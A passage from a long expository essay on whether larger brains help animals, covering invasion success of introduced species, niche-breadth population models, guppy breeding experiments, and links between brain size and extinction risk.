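The result in six of the seven realms is weaker evidence than it seems. In three of the six, the plausible range for the effect includes zero. Two of the three steepest slopes came from sub-Saharan Africa, which had two recorded failed introductions, and tropical Asia, which had one. So few failures make it nearly impossible to tell what causes them. A separate comparison of 16 families gives somewhat better support, since families with larger relative brain size had better records as colonists.

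The exception was Australasia, where species with smaller brains did better. Amiel and colleagues suggest that resources there are scarce, so an animal gains more by saving energy than by maintaining a large brain. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, so it still needs to be tested. If it is right, the value of a large brain depends on whether the new environment provides enough food to sustain it.

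Amiel and colleagues also caution that amphibians and reptiles have no brain structures directly analogous to the forebrain of birds and mammals, which researchers usually credit with flexible behavior. A larger brain might give a frog or lizard sharper senses or better coordination without making it a better learner. The same could be partly true of birds and mammals, in which case studies of brain size would overstate the value of cognition.

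John Drake (2007) compared 39 introduced fish species and found no relationship between brain size and whether they became established. Fecundity and how much the parents invest in their young did matter, according to Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species*. A sample this small could easily miss a modest effect, but probably not a very large one.

### Is it cognition that helps?

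Brain size is an imperfect stand-in for intelligence, but behavior can be measured directly. In *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions*, Wang and Liu (2021) studied 247 bird species using records of 12,269 introductions in 199 countries and regions. About 81% of the introductions had succeeded. They calculated each species' success rate and counted its reported feeding innovations in a database compiled from 204 bird journals. Species with more innovations established more often. Of the six factors in their model, only the number of founders had a larger effect than innovation, while brood size and habitat generalism had no detectable effect. New techniques for getting food predicted success somewhat better than new foods did, which fits the earlier finding that techniques are more closely tied to brain size.

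Wang and Liu used the raw number of reports and describe no correction for how much people study each species. Differences in study effort could produce their result on their own. A sparrow that has settled in thirty countries lives near many more birdwatchers than one that failed everywhere, so someone is more likely to see it do something unusual and report it to a journal. Establishment would then be causing the reports of innovation. Sol and Louis Lefebvre avoided much of this problem in an earlier study of birds in New Zealand (2000) by counting only innovations from the species' areas of origin. They too found that innovative, large-brained species did better, but their study covered only one country.

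Wang and Liu also found no correlation between innovation and brain size in the 144 species for which they had data on both (r = −0.05). That is hard to reconcile with the 2005 path analysis, in which brain size affected colonization success mainly through innovation. The most likely explanation is that counts for single species are too coarse, since 7,397 of the 8,645 species in the database had no reported innovations. Still, the two studies agree only that innovative birds are good colonists, and they disagree on whether large brains make birds innovative.

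Another approach is to give successful and unsuccessful colonists the same test. *Does Invasion Success Reflect Superior Cognitive Ability?* (Bezzina, Amiel and Shine, 2014) compared two small Australian lizards, the delicate skink and the common garden skink. They suit the comparison because they look alike, eat similar insects and live in the same suburbs. New Zealand's border inspectors have found both in cargo. Yet only the delicate skink has established itself outside its native range, in New Zealand, in Hawaii and on Lord Howe Island.

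The researchers caught 16 lizards of each species around Sydney and put each one in a Y-shaped maze once a day for 15 days, with a cricket always at the end of the same arm. Both species reached the cricket faster as the days went by because they froze less and searched the maze more quickly. They showed no sign of learning which arm it was in, since they were as likely to turn the wrong way on the last day as on the first. The delicate skink was the slower of the two because it spent more time motionless. Bezzina and colleagues think it may have felt exposed, since it prefers cover.

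Neither species passed the test, so it can't show which one learns better, and the result is weaker evidence against the role of cognition than it first appears. The study does offer another explanation for the delicate skink's success. Earlier work had found that this species both explores more and hides more, which would help it get into a shipping crate and stay there until the crate was overseas. That temperament could bring more founders to new places even if the species had no advantage in learning.

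*Can Cognitive Ability Give Invasive Species the Means to Succeed?* (Szabo, Damas-Moreira and Whiting, 2020) reviews other such comparisons, and the invaders did better in several of them. In Australia, introduced common mynas opened food containers faster than native noisy miners and tried a wider range of movements. In a later test on seven kinds of wild bird, the mynas and another invader, the European starling, also did well, but the native Australian raven did best.

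Gray squirrels in Britain are closer to a case of direct competition, because they have replaced native red squirrels across much of the country. When researchers offered both species nuts in puzzle boxes, more of the gray squirrels got the nuts out, although the red squirrels that solved the harder puzzle did so more efficiently. Gray squirrels also carry squirrelpox, a virus that rarely harms them but usually kills red squirrels, so their success, like that of the Spanish in the Americas, doesn't prove that they were more intelligent.

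All of these experiments tested invaders that had already established themselves. Szabo and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet directly linked an animal's cognition to its fitness and its success as an invader. They propose testing animals' learning first and then releasing them on small islands to see which populations survive. Until someone does that on a reasonable scale, the case that cognition helps invaders will rest on mostly consistent correlations.

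### Invaders with small brains or none

Many of the world's most successful invasive species have tiny brains or, like plants, none at all. The green crab, a European species that has spread to several other continents, tolerates a wide range of temperatures and salt levels, reproduces quickly and has a long larval stage during which currents and ships can carry it far. Kudzu, a vine from East Asia, has smothered trees and buildings across the American Southeast just by growing very fast.

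Animals with very small brains can also learn, however, and the better learners among them are sometimes the better invaders. Szabo and colleagues found that over five days, invasive green crabs improved more at finding a buried mussel than native blue crabs did. In another experiment, researchers exposed crayfish for two hours to the smell of goldfish paired with alarm chemicals from injured crayfish. An invasive North American species then avoided the smell for about four weeks, while its native competitor avoided it for only one.

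A European species of fruit fly reached Chile in the 1970s, and researchers later compared the Chilean flies with flies from the native range. The Chilean flies were no better at learning where to lay their eggs, but they laid more of them. A species that produces enough offspring can survive even if most of them make fatal mistakes, but deer that raise one fawn a year cannot. Flexible behavior is therefore probably more valuable to slow breeders. A large brain improves the chances of success among the vertebrates in the introduction records, but relying on one is not an especially common way for living things to colonize a new place.

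### Brains against numbers

A founding population can die out because the animals cannot feed themselves or escape local predators, so deaths outnumber births from the start. It can also die out through bad luck, such as a storm, a run of male offspring or a shortage of mates, even if the animals are doing fine on average. Releasing more animals mainly reduces the risk from bad luck. A large brain can reduce both risks, since animals that solve their problems survive longer, and a population with fewer deaths is less exposed to chance.

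Suppose that each pair of crows has a 15% chance of founding a lasting line on a new island, and each pair of finches has 10%. If the pairs succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* pairs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where *p* is the chance for a single pair. Five pairs of crows have a 56% chance and five pairs of finches 41%, so the crows' flexibility makes a useful difference. But *twenty* pairs of finches have an 88% chance. These figures are invented and probably too kind to small groups, which also suffer from inbreeding and trouble finding mates. They show how an advantage that is real for each animal can lose to a larger shipment.

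The number of animals introduced is also hard to separate from their intelligence, because people like clever animals. Parrots have long been popular pets, partly for their intelligence, and some escape. As of 2023, birdwatchers had seen 73 introduced parrot species in the contiguous United States, and about a third of them had bred there. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* (Dickinson, Young and colleagues, 2023) found no evidence that species with larger relative brain size were more likely to breed (p = 0.341). Only the time since a species first appeared made a detectable difference. Cockatoos did poorly, even though one species, Goffin's cockatoo, is known for using tools.

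This null result is weaker than it looks. Nearly all parrots have large brains for birds, so comparing them with each other may miss an advantage they share over other birds. A species could also count as a failure because a few escaped pets never had a chance to breed. Dickinson and colleagues call their model cursory and note that it leaves out founder number. Their other figures suggest that founder number was important, since five of the ten most heavily traded parrot genera have well-established populations in the United States. A species that arrived earlier has also had more years to escape.

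Where birds are released may matter more than their brain size or how many are released. Redding, Pigot and colleagues (2019) found in *Location-level processes drive the establishment of alien bird populations worldwide* that success depended mainly on conditions at the release site, especially a suitable climate and the presence of other introduced species. The traits of the species and the size of the founding group were secondary, though still important.

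The mammal study allows a rough comparison between the effects of brain size and founder number. Founder number had a coefficient of 0.938, which can't be the effect of each extra animal, because ten more deer would then multiply the odds of success by almost 12,000. If Sol and colleagues instead used the logarithm of founder number, with the same base as for brain mass, then doubling a species' brain mass would improve its odds about as much as releasing four times as many animals (2 to the power 1.938/0.938 is about 4.2), whichever base they used. That is a large benefit for a species that arrives with a dozen animals, but it isn't decisive, because a rival with half the brain mass could make up for it by arriving with about fifty.

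## Niche breadth and the cost of a large brain

Animals introduced to a new country, such as deer, have to adjust to the move only once. Most animals live where their ancestors did, and for them a flexible brain is worth having only if its benefits outweigh its disadvantages over ordinary good and bad years. The average claim is that they do, and a simple model of population growth shows what this depends on.

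### The arithmetic of good and bad years

Suppose the finches on the island multiply by 1.8 in a good year for seeds and by 0.4 in a bad one. The crows eat many foods but none very efficiently, so they multiply by 1.05 every year. If half the years are good, the finches have the higher average multiplier, (1.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 1.1, but their population shrinks because growth compounds. A good year and a bad year together multiply it by 1.8 × 0.4 = 0.72, so 1,000 finches become 720 after two years and about 190 after ten. Over the same ten years, 1,000 crows become about 1,630.

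Long-run growth therefore follows the geometric mean, which comes from multiplying the yearly figures together instead of adding them. If a share *p* of years is good, the finches' typical yearly multiplier is

1.8ᵖ × 0.4¹⁻ᵖ

To find the break-even point, set this equal to 1.05 and take logarithms:

p × log 1.8 + (1 − p) × log 0.4 = log 1.05

The solution is *p* ≈ 0.64, so the finches win in the long run only if more than about 64% of years are good.

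In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the ecologist Richard Levins used the general form of this expression to work out when a species should evolve a broad niche. He contrasted variation over time with variation across space. If seeds do well in some valleys and badly in others every year, and each bird feeds in many valleys, the ordinary average applies. The finches then need good conditions in only 46% of valleys to beat the crows. The same amount of variation favors breadth much more when it occurs between years than between places.

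Levins concluded that uncertain environments lead to broad niches, while environments that are varied but predictable lead to specialization. He knew that each of his models was too simple, so he checked that several models with different simplifications led to the same result.

This comparison leaves out the fact that real populations stop growing when they run out of room. Crowding doesn't change the result as long as it reduces both species by the same proportion, because the ratio of finches to crows still follows their geometric means.

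In the model, specialists do surprisingly well despite rare disasters. If 99 years in 100 are good and a blight in the hundredth leaves only one finch in a thousand alive, the finches' long-run multiplier, a geometric mean, is still about 1.67. But if the blight kills every finch, that year's multiplier is zero, which makes the long-run multiplier zero too. An island with only 500 finches would probably lose them all even in the milder blight. Breadth therefore helps most when conditions change often, or when a single change could wipe out a whole population.

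### Breadth without cognition

This arithmetic is the same whether a species' breadth comes from its brain or its body. The crows' steady 1.05 could come from learning, but it could also come from thick feathers, a gut that digests almost anything, or a tolerance for heat and cold. The green crab's niche is broad for physical reasons like these.

A lineage can have a broad niche even when each of its members has a narrow one. Donaldson-Matasci, Lachmann and Bergstrom (2008), in *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty*, compare generalists with *bet-hedgers*, which produce a mixture of specialized offspring. Suppose one kind of finch hatches half its chicks with bills for seeds and half with bills for insects, and that insects thrive in exactly the years when seeds fail. The chicks suited to the year multiply by 1.8 and the others by 0.4, so the lineage multiplies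 by 1.1 every year. It grows faster than the crows, even though every finch is a specialist.

Bet-hedging wins here because the trade-off is so strong that a generalist does rather badly at everything. If the crows managed 1.2 instead of 1.05, they would win. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues illustrate this with a model of frogs that breed in temporary ponds. Tadpoles that take longer to turn into frogs grow larger, but risk dying when the pond dries up. Over much of the model's range, a mixture of tadpoles that change at 34 days and at 48 days does better than tadpoles that all change at any single age in between. Desert plants face a similar choice over how many seeds should sprout in a given year. In the simplest model, where a sprouting seed survives only in a good year, the best fraction to sprout equals the probability of a good year.

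These models assume that each individual's type is fixed during development, which leaves out learning. An animal that learns can eat seeds in a seed year and insects in an insect year, so it doesn't have to compromise between the two or gamble on which type of offspring will do well. If it could switch perfectly, without losing time or energy, it would multiply by 1.8 every year and beat every other strategy in the example. Real learners make mistakes, take time to switch and need energy to run their brains. The value of intelligence in a changing environment depends on how much of that ideal growth remains after these losses.

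### Do larger brains go with broader niches?

To compare species, ecologists need a number for niche breadth. Levins proposed one that is still in use:

B = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … )

Each *p* is the share of a species' diet, time or numbers that belongs to one resource or habitat. A crow that eats five foods in equal amounts has a breadth of 5. A finch that gets 90% of its food from one plant and 10% from another has a breadth of 1 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2. Levins applied the measure to Puerto Rican fruit flies, based on how evenly each species was spread over 21 collections in 1962. One species scored 15.7 and another 4.2. Fruit flies all have tiny brains, so species can differ nearly fourfold in this kind of breadth without differing much in intelligence.

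Ducatez, Clavel and Lefebvre (2015), in *Ecological generalism and behavioural innovation in birds*, found that bird species with varied diets had larger brains, but species that use many habitats did not. They also compared both kinds of breadth with 2,339 reports of feeding innovations from 765 species, separating new techniques from new foods. Species with varied diets had higher rates of both kinds of innovation. Species that use many habitats had tried more new foods, perhaps because they come across more things to eat, but had not used more new techniques.

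That result helps explain why habitat generalism didn't seem to help introduced birds once Wang and Liu accounted for innovation. It also means that the range of habitats a species uses is a poor guide to its intelligence. Sayol and colleagues support the link with diet. They found that birds with broader diets tended to have larger brains for their body size, even after accounting for climate, social life and development.

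Uneven study effort could also bias these innovation counts, but it affects brain measurements from museum skulls much less. The link between diet and brain size is therefore the more reliable part of the result.

Testing two species that live side by side removes some other differences. In *Linking cognition to ecology in wild sympatric mouse lemur species*, Henke-von der Malsburg, Kappeler and Fichtel (2021) tested two lemurs in Kirindy Forest in western Madagascar. Both species are nocturnal and forage alone. The gray mouse lemur lives in many kinds of forest, including badly damaged ones, and eats a varied diet. Madame Berthe's mouse lemur, the smallest living primate, lives in one small region and has a much narrower diet. On a version of Levins's measure of niche breadth that runs from 0 to 1, the gray mouse lemur scores 0.63 and Madame Berthe's 0.12.

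The researchers caught 120 gray and 34 Madame Berthe's mouse lemurs, kept them for a few nights and gave them tests with banana as the reward. In 1,104 tests, the two species differed on 13 of 21 measures. The gray mouse lemurs were quicker to get banana out of a box with six lidded wells, opened more of the wells and kept trying for longer. They also made fewer errors in a maze and adapted better when the experimenters moved the reward. But Madame Berthe's mouse lemurs needed fewer trials to learn which of four patterned shapes marked the banana, and to learn the new shape when the experimenters changed it. The two species did about equally well on self-control and on pulling in food with a string.

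The generalist did better at finding new solutions and keeping track of places, but the specialist learned fixed signals faster, which would suit an animal whose surroundings rarely change. Scores on different tests also correlated too weakly to show a general factor, either within each species or across both. Only 29 animals completed every test, but a comparison of 95 animals on fewer tests gave the same result. These results also come from a single comparison between two species that have evolved separately for about 9 million years, so many differences besides diet could have produced them.

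*Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* found a similar split in a larger test of 203 birds from 15 species of passerines, the order that includes crows, finches and sparrows. Species that were better at getting food out of puzzles had larger brains and more reported technical innovations in the wild. How well a species learned which signal marked the food, relearned it after a switch, or showed self-control was unrelated to its brain size, innovation or puzzle-solving. These results support using innovation reports as a measure of problem-solving, but count against using problem-solving as a measure of flexible thinking in general.

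### Which came first, the brain or the broad diet?

Ducatez and colleagues give two explanations for their result. Intelligence may come first and allow birds to add more foods to their diet, or birds that already have varied diets may benefit more from being clever and so evolve larger brains. Both could be true, with each new food making a slightly larger brain worthwhile.

A third possibility is that innovation comes from a simpler trait than intelligence. *Persistence associated with extractive foraging explains variation in innovation in Darwin's finches* argues that feeding conditions may favor a single trait, such as persistence, with innovation as a side effect. A bird that has to dig its food out of bark needs persistence, which will sometimes also help it open a puzzle box. The gray mouse lemurs fit this account about as well as one based on intelligence, since they were both more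 persistent and more innovative. Persistence is still useful to an animal in trouble, but it wouldn't help with problems that require insight or memory, so it would be a much narrower advantage than general intelligence.

Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are only distantly related to vertebrates, so they provide a separate check. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) compiled data on all 79 species with comparable measurements of adult brains. Most live short and largely solitary lives, so they can't have evolved large brains to manage relationships in a stable group. Relative to body size, species that live on or near the seafloor had larger brains than open-water species, and species found in shallower water had larger brains than those found deeper. Living near the seafloor mattered about two-thirds as much as body size,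 although the estimate is imprecise.

Basava and colleagues mainly compared types of habitat, so their result doesn't prove that larger brains go with broader niches. A seafloor octopus might live on a single reef and eat mostly crabs. The range of depths a species uses, the study's closest measure of habitat breadth, had no positive link with brain size, and data on the variety of diets were too sparse to rely on. The seafloor also tends to offer more food than open water. Animals there may have larger brains because they need them to deal with a complicated place, or only because they have enough food to support them.

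Basava and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show what causes what. A complex habitat may favor larger brains, larger brains may let a species move into such a habitat, or the habitat may favor some other trait that evolves together with the brain. The same three explanations could apply to the birds and lemurs. Choosing among them requires an experiment that changes brain size and measures what else changes.

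### What a large brain costs

The energy that brains use probably helps explain why so many animals have small ones. The human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, according to *The restless brain*. A mental task often adds less than 5% to the brain's resting energy use, so an animal can't save much energy by leaving its brain idle in years when survival is easy.

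The brain uses a much smaller share of resting energy in other mammals than in humans. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* gives estimates of 3–4% for most mammals and about 8% for monkeys and apes as a group. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives a slightly higher range of 9–13% for chimpanzees, compared with 19–24% for adult humans.

The burden is heaviest early in life, when an animal is least able to feed itself. A newborn human's brain uses about 87% of the body's resting energy, and a five-year-old's uses about 44%. *From fossils to mind* puts the share at over 60% during the period when a child's brain is forming connections fastest. Others have to supply this energy for years. Birds show a milder version of this pattern. Sayol and colleagues found that species with larger brains for their size spend longer in the egg. Large-brained birds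 typically also need longer care from their parents, which limits how many chicks a parent can raise.

Migratory birds suggest that animals also trade brains against muscle. Leaving for the northern winter is another way to survive a variable climate without much problem-solving. Sayol and colleagues found that migrants had smaller brains for their body size than birds that stay put, and the farther a species traveled, the smaller its brain tended to be. A large brain may use too much energy and weigh too much for long flights. It may also be less useful to a bird that spends the winter somewhere mild. Comparing species can't show which explanation is right.

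### Breeding guppies for bigger brains

Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues tested the drawbacks of a large brain by breeding guppies, small freshwater fish, for brain size, starting with 75 pairs in each of three separate populations. A guppy's brain can't be weighed while the fish is alive, so they let each pair produce at least two broods, then killed the parents and compared their brain size with the size predicted from their body length. In each population, offspring of the parents with the largest relative brain size founded one line, and offspring of those with the smallest founded another.

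After two generations, the large-brained females did better on a learning test. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and produced 19% fewer offspring. In the comparisons across species, a third trait could have caused both large brains and small families. That is much less likely here because the researchers chose the parents by brain size and the differences appeared in three separate populations. Genes that affect both the brain and fertility could still be responsible, but evolving a larger brain would then still mean having fewer offspring.

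A fish that has 19% fewer offspring breaks even only if each one is about 23% more likely to survive and breed (1 / 0.81 ≈ 1.23). In the island example, suppose the crow population would multiply by 1.30 every year if large brains didn't reduce the number of offspring. A 19% cut lowers that to 1.05, and the share of good years the finches need to win falls from 78% to 64%. This calculation overstates the harm to a long-lived bird because it treats a loss of offspring as an equal loss of growth, while the bird's numbers also depend on adults that survive from year to year.

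The benefit is harder to establish than the cost. In the learning test, the researchers placed cards with two or four symbols at the ends of a tank and trained each fish to choose one of the numbers by feeding it at that end. They then removed the food and recorded which card the fish swam to first. The psychologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe objected that the large-brained fish might have been hungrier, and so had more practice, or might have preferred four symbols from the start.

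Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* that every fish had eaten every day, and that large-brained fish were no keener to eat an unfamiliar pellet (p = 0.176). They also reported that large- and small-brained fish differed in performance after training (p = 0.006), while untrained fish from the same lines showed no clear difference in which number they preferred (p = 0.192). The point about daily feeding is a good one, since the fish had no other food, but the other two are weaker. The pellet test involved only 24 fish, too few to rule out a difference. The training comparison would have been stronger if it had tested whether the gap between large- and small-brained fish was significantly wider in trained fish than in untrained fish.

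Large-brained fish did better in most later experiments. Large-brained males learned a maze faster when the reward was a chance to mate. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* lists further advantages in spatial tasks, in choosing mates and in surviving predators. But in its own experiment, researchers trained female guppies to choose one of two colors and then reversed the correct color ten times. They expected the large-brained fish to learn the pattern of reversals sooner, but brain size made no difference to the fish's strategy. This failure is important for general intelligence because the task rewards a fish for using what it learned from earlier reversals to handle the next one.

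The survival benefit was also limited to females, according to *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*. And the costs go beyond the gut and family size. *Selection for brain size impairs innate, but not adaptive immune responses* found that breeding for larger brains weakened innate immunity, the general defenses that don't depend on earlier exposure.

The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped develop the idea that larger brains evolved in exchange for smaller guts, told National Geographic in *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was "a bit concerned" about extending the guppy result to other species. She wanted similar experiments in mammals such as mice, because different animals may meet the demands of a larger brain in different ways. In humans, for example, other people can help feed a mother and her child. The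 experiment shows that evolving a larger brain can greatly reduce the number of offspring a species has, but it doesn't measure the effect in birds or mammals.

### Two ways to survive the winter

Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, found that birds that stay all year in the most variable climates tend to have either large or small brains for their size, with almost nothing in between. One might instead expect medium-sized brains to be the best compromise, if a large brain uses a lot of energy but the flexibility it provides is useful in harsh, unpredictable climates.

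The study began with 1,280 species of birds that don't migrate, and left out seabirds because weather records from land are a poor guide to conditions at sea. The researchers used more than a century of temperature and rainfall data to divide the world into six climate regions, from warm and steady to cold, seasonal and unpredictable. For each region, they plotted how many species had brains of each relative size.

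A region with few species can have an unusual spread of brain sizes by chance, so the researchers compared each region with random draws. For a region with 50 species, they picked 50 at random from all 1,280, recorded the spread of brain sizes, and repeated this 10,000 times. They then checked whether the real region had more or fewer species than the draws at 15 points along the scale of relative brain size, correcting for the number of comparisons. In most of the world, the brain sizes of resident birds formed an ordinary bell curve. In the cold, variable regions, both large and small brains were more common than chance would explain, and medium ones were conspicuously missing.

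The 623 migratory species in their data showed no such gap, even those that breed in the same cold regions. Since migrants leave before winter, this suggests that winter is the main cause. It also makes it less likely that northern summers, or the way people measure northern birds, produced the pattern.

Large-brained residents such as crows, owls and woodpeckers get through the winter by finding or storing good food. They may hide it in autumn, search in groups or change how they hunt. Grouse, the exception in Sayol and colleagues' data, have some of the smallest brains for their size of any birds. The buds, twigs and conifer needles they eat are easy to find even in deep snow, but so fibrous that digesting them requires a large gut, which takes a lot of energy to maintain. A large body also holds more fat and loses heat more slowly. Many small-brained birds lay a lot of eggs, so their numbers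 can recover after a bad winter.

To test whether a large brain rules out this way of life, Fristoe and Botero used quantile regression, which can follow the edges of the data as well as the middle. They fitted one line above 90% of species and another above only 10%. Some small-brained birds ate almost nothing but leaves, buds and twigs, while others ate none. As relative brain size rose, the upper limit on the share of this tough plant food in the diet fell. The number of eggs laid per year followed a similar pattern. Small-brained species ranged from slow to very fast breeders, while large-brained species were confined to the slower end.

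The limit on eggs has stronger statistical support than the limit on diet, though it comes from only 272 species. The limit on diet lost its statistical significance (p = 0.06) when relative brain size was calculated in a simpler way, without correcting for ancestry. Still, the birds in the harshest regions fit the account well. Almost all the small-brained residents there can live on tough plant food. Species that combine a small brain with either a small body or slow breeding are nearly absent there, though both combinations are common enough in the tropics.

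Fristoe and Botero suggest that a medium-sized brain uses too much energy to leave room for a large gut and many eggs, but isn't good enough to solve the problems of winter. For example, a bird that remembers only half of the places where it hid food may still starve. If they are right, the benefits of intelligence don't rise steadily with brain size, and a species with a medium-sized brain could be worse off than one with a small or large brain. They haven't measured death rates across the range of brain sizes, so this remains a proposal. It might help explain why environmental variation accounted for so little of the difference in brain size in the study by Sayol and colleagues, since a straight line fits poorly when species in variable environments cluster at both small and large brains.

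Shared ancestry is a more serious concern. The random draws don't correct for it, and many of the small-brained birds in cold regions are grouse and their relatives, so their success may reflect only a few evolutionary events. Fristoe and Botero think both groups probably had the useful traits before they faced hard winters. The gap at medium brain sizes could then partly reflect which families of birds were available to move north or stay as the climate cooled. This weakens the claim that medium brains can't work, but it hardly affects the claim that small ones can, because a single successful lineage would be enough to show that.

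More resident species in these regions rely on large brains than on small ones, so flexibility is the more common solution, but it hasn't won in any stronger sense. Ravens and grouse have lived through the same winters in the same forests for a very long time without either replacing the other. This is partly because they rarely eat the same food, so their coexistence doesn't test the contest claim. A raven can't live on conifer needles, so it can't outcompete a grouse for them however clever it is.

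The two strategies also expose birds to different dangers. After a winter that kills most of a valley's grouse, the survivors can each raise a large brood the next summer. A large-brained species may lose fewer birds to the cold, but it replaces its losses slowly, which is a liability when adults are dying from causes other than winter.

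## Brain size and extinction

The biologist Eric Abelson has published two studies of brain size and extinction, with opposite results. Among carnivores of the past 40 million years, species with larger brains for their body size survived more often, but mammal species alive today are more likely to be endangered if they have larger brains. Other researchers have found similar evidence for both results, so neither seems to be due to chance. The results differ partly because the studies count different species, and the rest of the difference seems to depend on what is killing the animals.

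### When large brains protected species

UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes a study of 224 carnivore species, from bear dogs that died out more than 33 million years ago to living wolves. Abelson looked at which of them went extinct between 40 million and 12,000 years ago. Among weasel-sized animals, species with brains twice as large had considerably lower odds of extinction at any given time. Brain size made little difference for the largest tenth of the species.

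People had almost nothing to do with these extinctions, so the result concerns older dangers, such as a changing climate or a shortage of prey. Large-brained species lasted longer even though large-brained carnivores need more energy and tend to breed more slowly, so the result is net of these disadvantages. That makes it some of the best evidence for the average claim, at least among small and medium-sized carnivores.

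*Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione et al., 2022) covers a much shorter period, from about 115,000 to 500 years ago, when the climate changed quickly, people reached new continents, and many of the largest land mammals disappeared. Brains don't fossilize, so the researchers used the volume of the space inside the skull, measured in 3,616 specimens of 50 extinct and 291 living species. On average, the survivors had brains 83% larger than extinct species of the same body size. The gap shrank to 53% when the researchers allowed for differences between orders of mammals, and to 14% when they accounted for the evolutionary relationships among all the species.

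The gap shrank so much because most of the raw difference lies between groups of related species. Ground sloths, the giant marsupials of Australia and the glyptodonts (huge armored relatives of armadillos) all had small brains for their size, and almost none of their large species survived. In the data, the heaviest glyptodont weighed about 1.5 tonnes, while its heaviest living relative is an armadillo of about 7 kg. But these animals also lived in South America and Australia, which lost more large mammals than other continents and where animals had never encountered human hunters before. Comparing a ground sloth with an elephant therefore can't separate the effect of the sloth's small brain from the effect of where it lived. The 14% figure is more trustworthy because it depends more on comparisons between relatives.

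Dembitzer and colleagues also turned the question around and tried to predict which species went extinct. With body mass and ancestry alone, the model had an R² (roughly, the share of the variation it accounts for) of 0.81. Adding brain size raised this only to 0.84. That makes brain size look unimportant, but its coefficient was large: −10.73 for each tenfold increase in brain volume, with a standard error of 3.03. For a brain 14% larger than that of another species with the same body mass, the change in the log-odds of extinction is

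−10.73 × log₁₀(1.14) ≈ −0.61

which lowers the odds of extinction by about 46%. Allowing for the uncertainty in the coefficient, the reduction could be anywhere from about 24% to 61%. A strong effect can add little to R² when species don't differ much in the trait. The mammals in the data ranged from 1.4 kg to 11 tonnes, so body mass had far more room to matter than relative brain size did.

The survivors probably didn't evolve larger brains in response to the crisis, because brain size had changed at similar rates in the lineages that survived and those that died out. Their brains had grown earlier, for other reasons, and seem to have helped them in conditions that no ancestor had faced. This supports the novelty claim, though human hunters and the changing climate were both new, and the data can't separate their effects.

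### Why living mammals show the opposite

To study present-day extinction risk, biologists mostly use the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which rates species from "least concern" to "critically endangered". *Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals* (Abelson, 2016) compared these ratings with the relative brain size of several hundred mammal species. Species with relatively larger brains were at greater risk, especially among small mammals. Stanford's announcement of the study noted that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

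Marsupials only partly fit this pattern. *Testing hypotheses of marsupial brain size variation using phylogenetic multiple imputations* found that vulnerable species had larger brains among large-bodied marsupials but smaller brains among small-bodied ones. So the role of body size remains unclear.

*Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues, 2016) examined how a large brain could endanger a species. A large brain might raise extinction risk by slowing reproduction, lower it by making behavior more flexible, or do both. A simple correlation combines these effects, so the study used path analysis, the method Sol and colleagues had applied to introduced birds.

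The study recorded brain mass, body mass, length of pregnancy, age at weaning, litter size and population density for 474 mammal species, and scored each species' Red List rating from 0 to 4. It used 36 diagrams, each with a different set of arrows showing which traits might affect which others. In some diagrams only body mass affected breeding and population density, in some only brain mass did, and in the rest both did.

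Any such diagram makes predictions about what should *not* be correlated. Suppose brain size affects risk only by lengthening pregnancy and delaying weaning. Then two species that match in the other traits should face the same risk, even if one has a much larger brain. The researchers tested each prediction of this kind, correcting for ancestry, and combined the resulting p-values into one number:

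C = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + …)

A large C means that the data contain correlations that the diagram rules out. Every diagram in which only body mass or only brain mass had a role failed this test. The diagrams in which both had a role passed, and the best of them fit the data well (C = 20.4, p = 0.44).

The last step was to estimate the strength of each arrow. To find the effect along a route, you multiply the strengths of its arrows, and the total effect of brain size is

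total effect = direct effect + sum of the effects along all indirect routes

For example, suppose that a brain one standard deviation larger lengthens pregnancy by 0.5 standard deviations, and that each additional standard deviation of pregnancy length raises the risk score by 0.2. The larger brain then adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the risk score through longer pregnancy, even if brain size has no direct effect on risk.

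In the best diagram, mammals with larger brains had longer pregnancies, weaned their young later and had smaller litters. Longer pregnancies and later weaning were associated with greater extinction risk, but litter size did not affect risk once the diagram included the other traits. Brain size did not directly raise or lower risk, so in this model large brains raise risk indirectly, with no benefit to offset the increase. The IUCN lists 21 of the species partly because they are rare, which would have made the link between rarity and risk circular, but the results stayed the same without them.

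The evidence that larger brains raise extinction risk by slowing breeding is stronger than the evidence that they give no direct protection. In a separate analysis that treated the extinction-risk ratings as ordered categories, the direct effect of brain mass had a 95% interval from −1.07 to 2.11, where negative values mean protection. The interval for pregnancy length was much narrower, from 0.08 to 1.05. Brain mass, body mass and breeding speed all vary together, so their separate effects are hard to estimate. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found no direct benefit, but one could exist that was too small or too variable for them to detect.

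The same indirect disadvantage appeared in separate analyses of carnivores, primates and even-toed hoofed mammals, so the reversal in Abelson's two results isn't just a difference between carnivores and other mammals. Living carnivores with large brains are now at greater risk too, though large brains helped carnivores for most of their history. They may face a further disadvantage, since *The impact of environmental factors on the evolution of brain size* found that carnivores with larger brains relative to body size live in smaller geographic ranges, and a species with a small range is easier to wipe out.

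Among primates alone, a larger brain was associated with greater extinction risk even after the model accounted for breeding and population density. A factor missing from the model, such as demand for the more intelligent primates as pets, could explain this.

Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues thought birds might be able to raise large-brained young without having fewer of them, because in many species others help the mother feed her chicks. If that is right, the danger to mammals comes less from large brains themselves than from having fewer young.

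### Counting the species already lost

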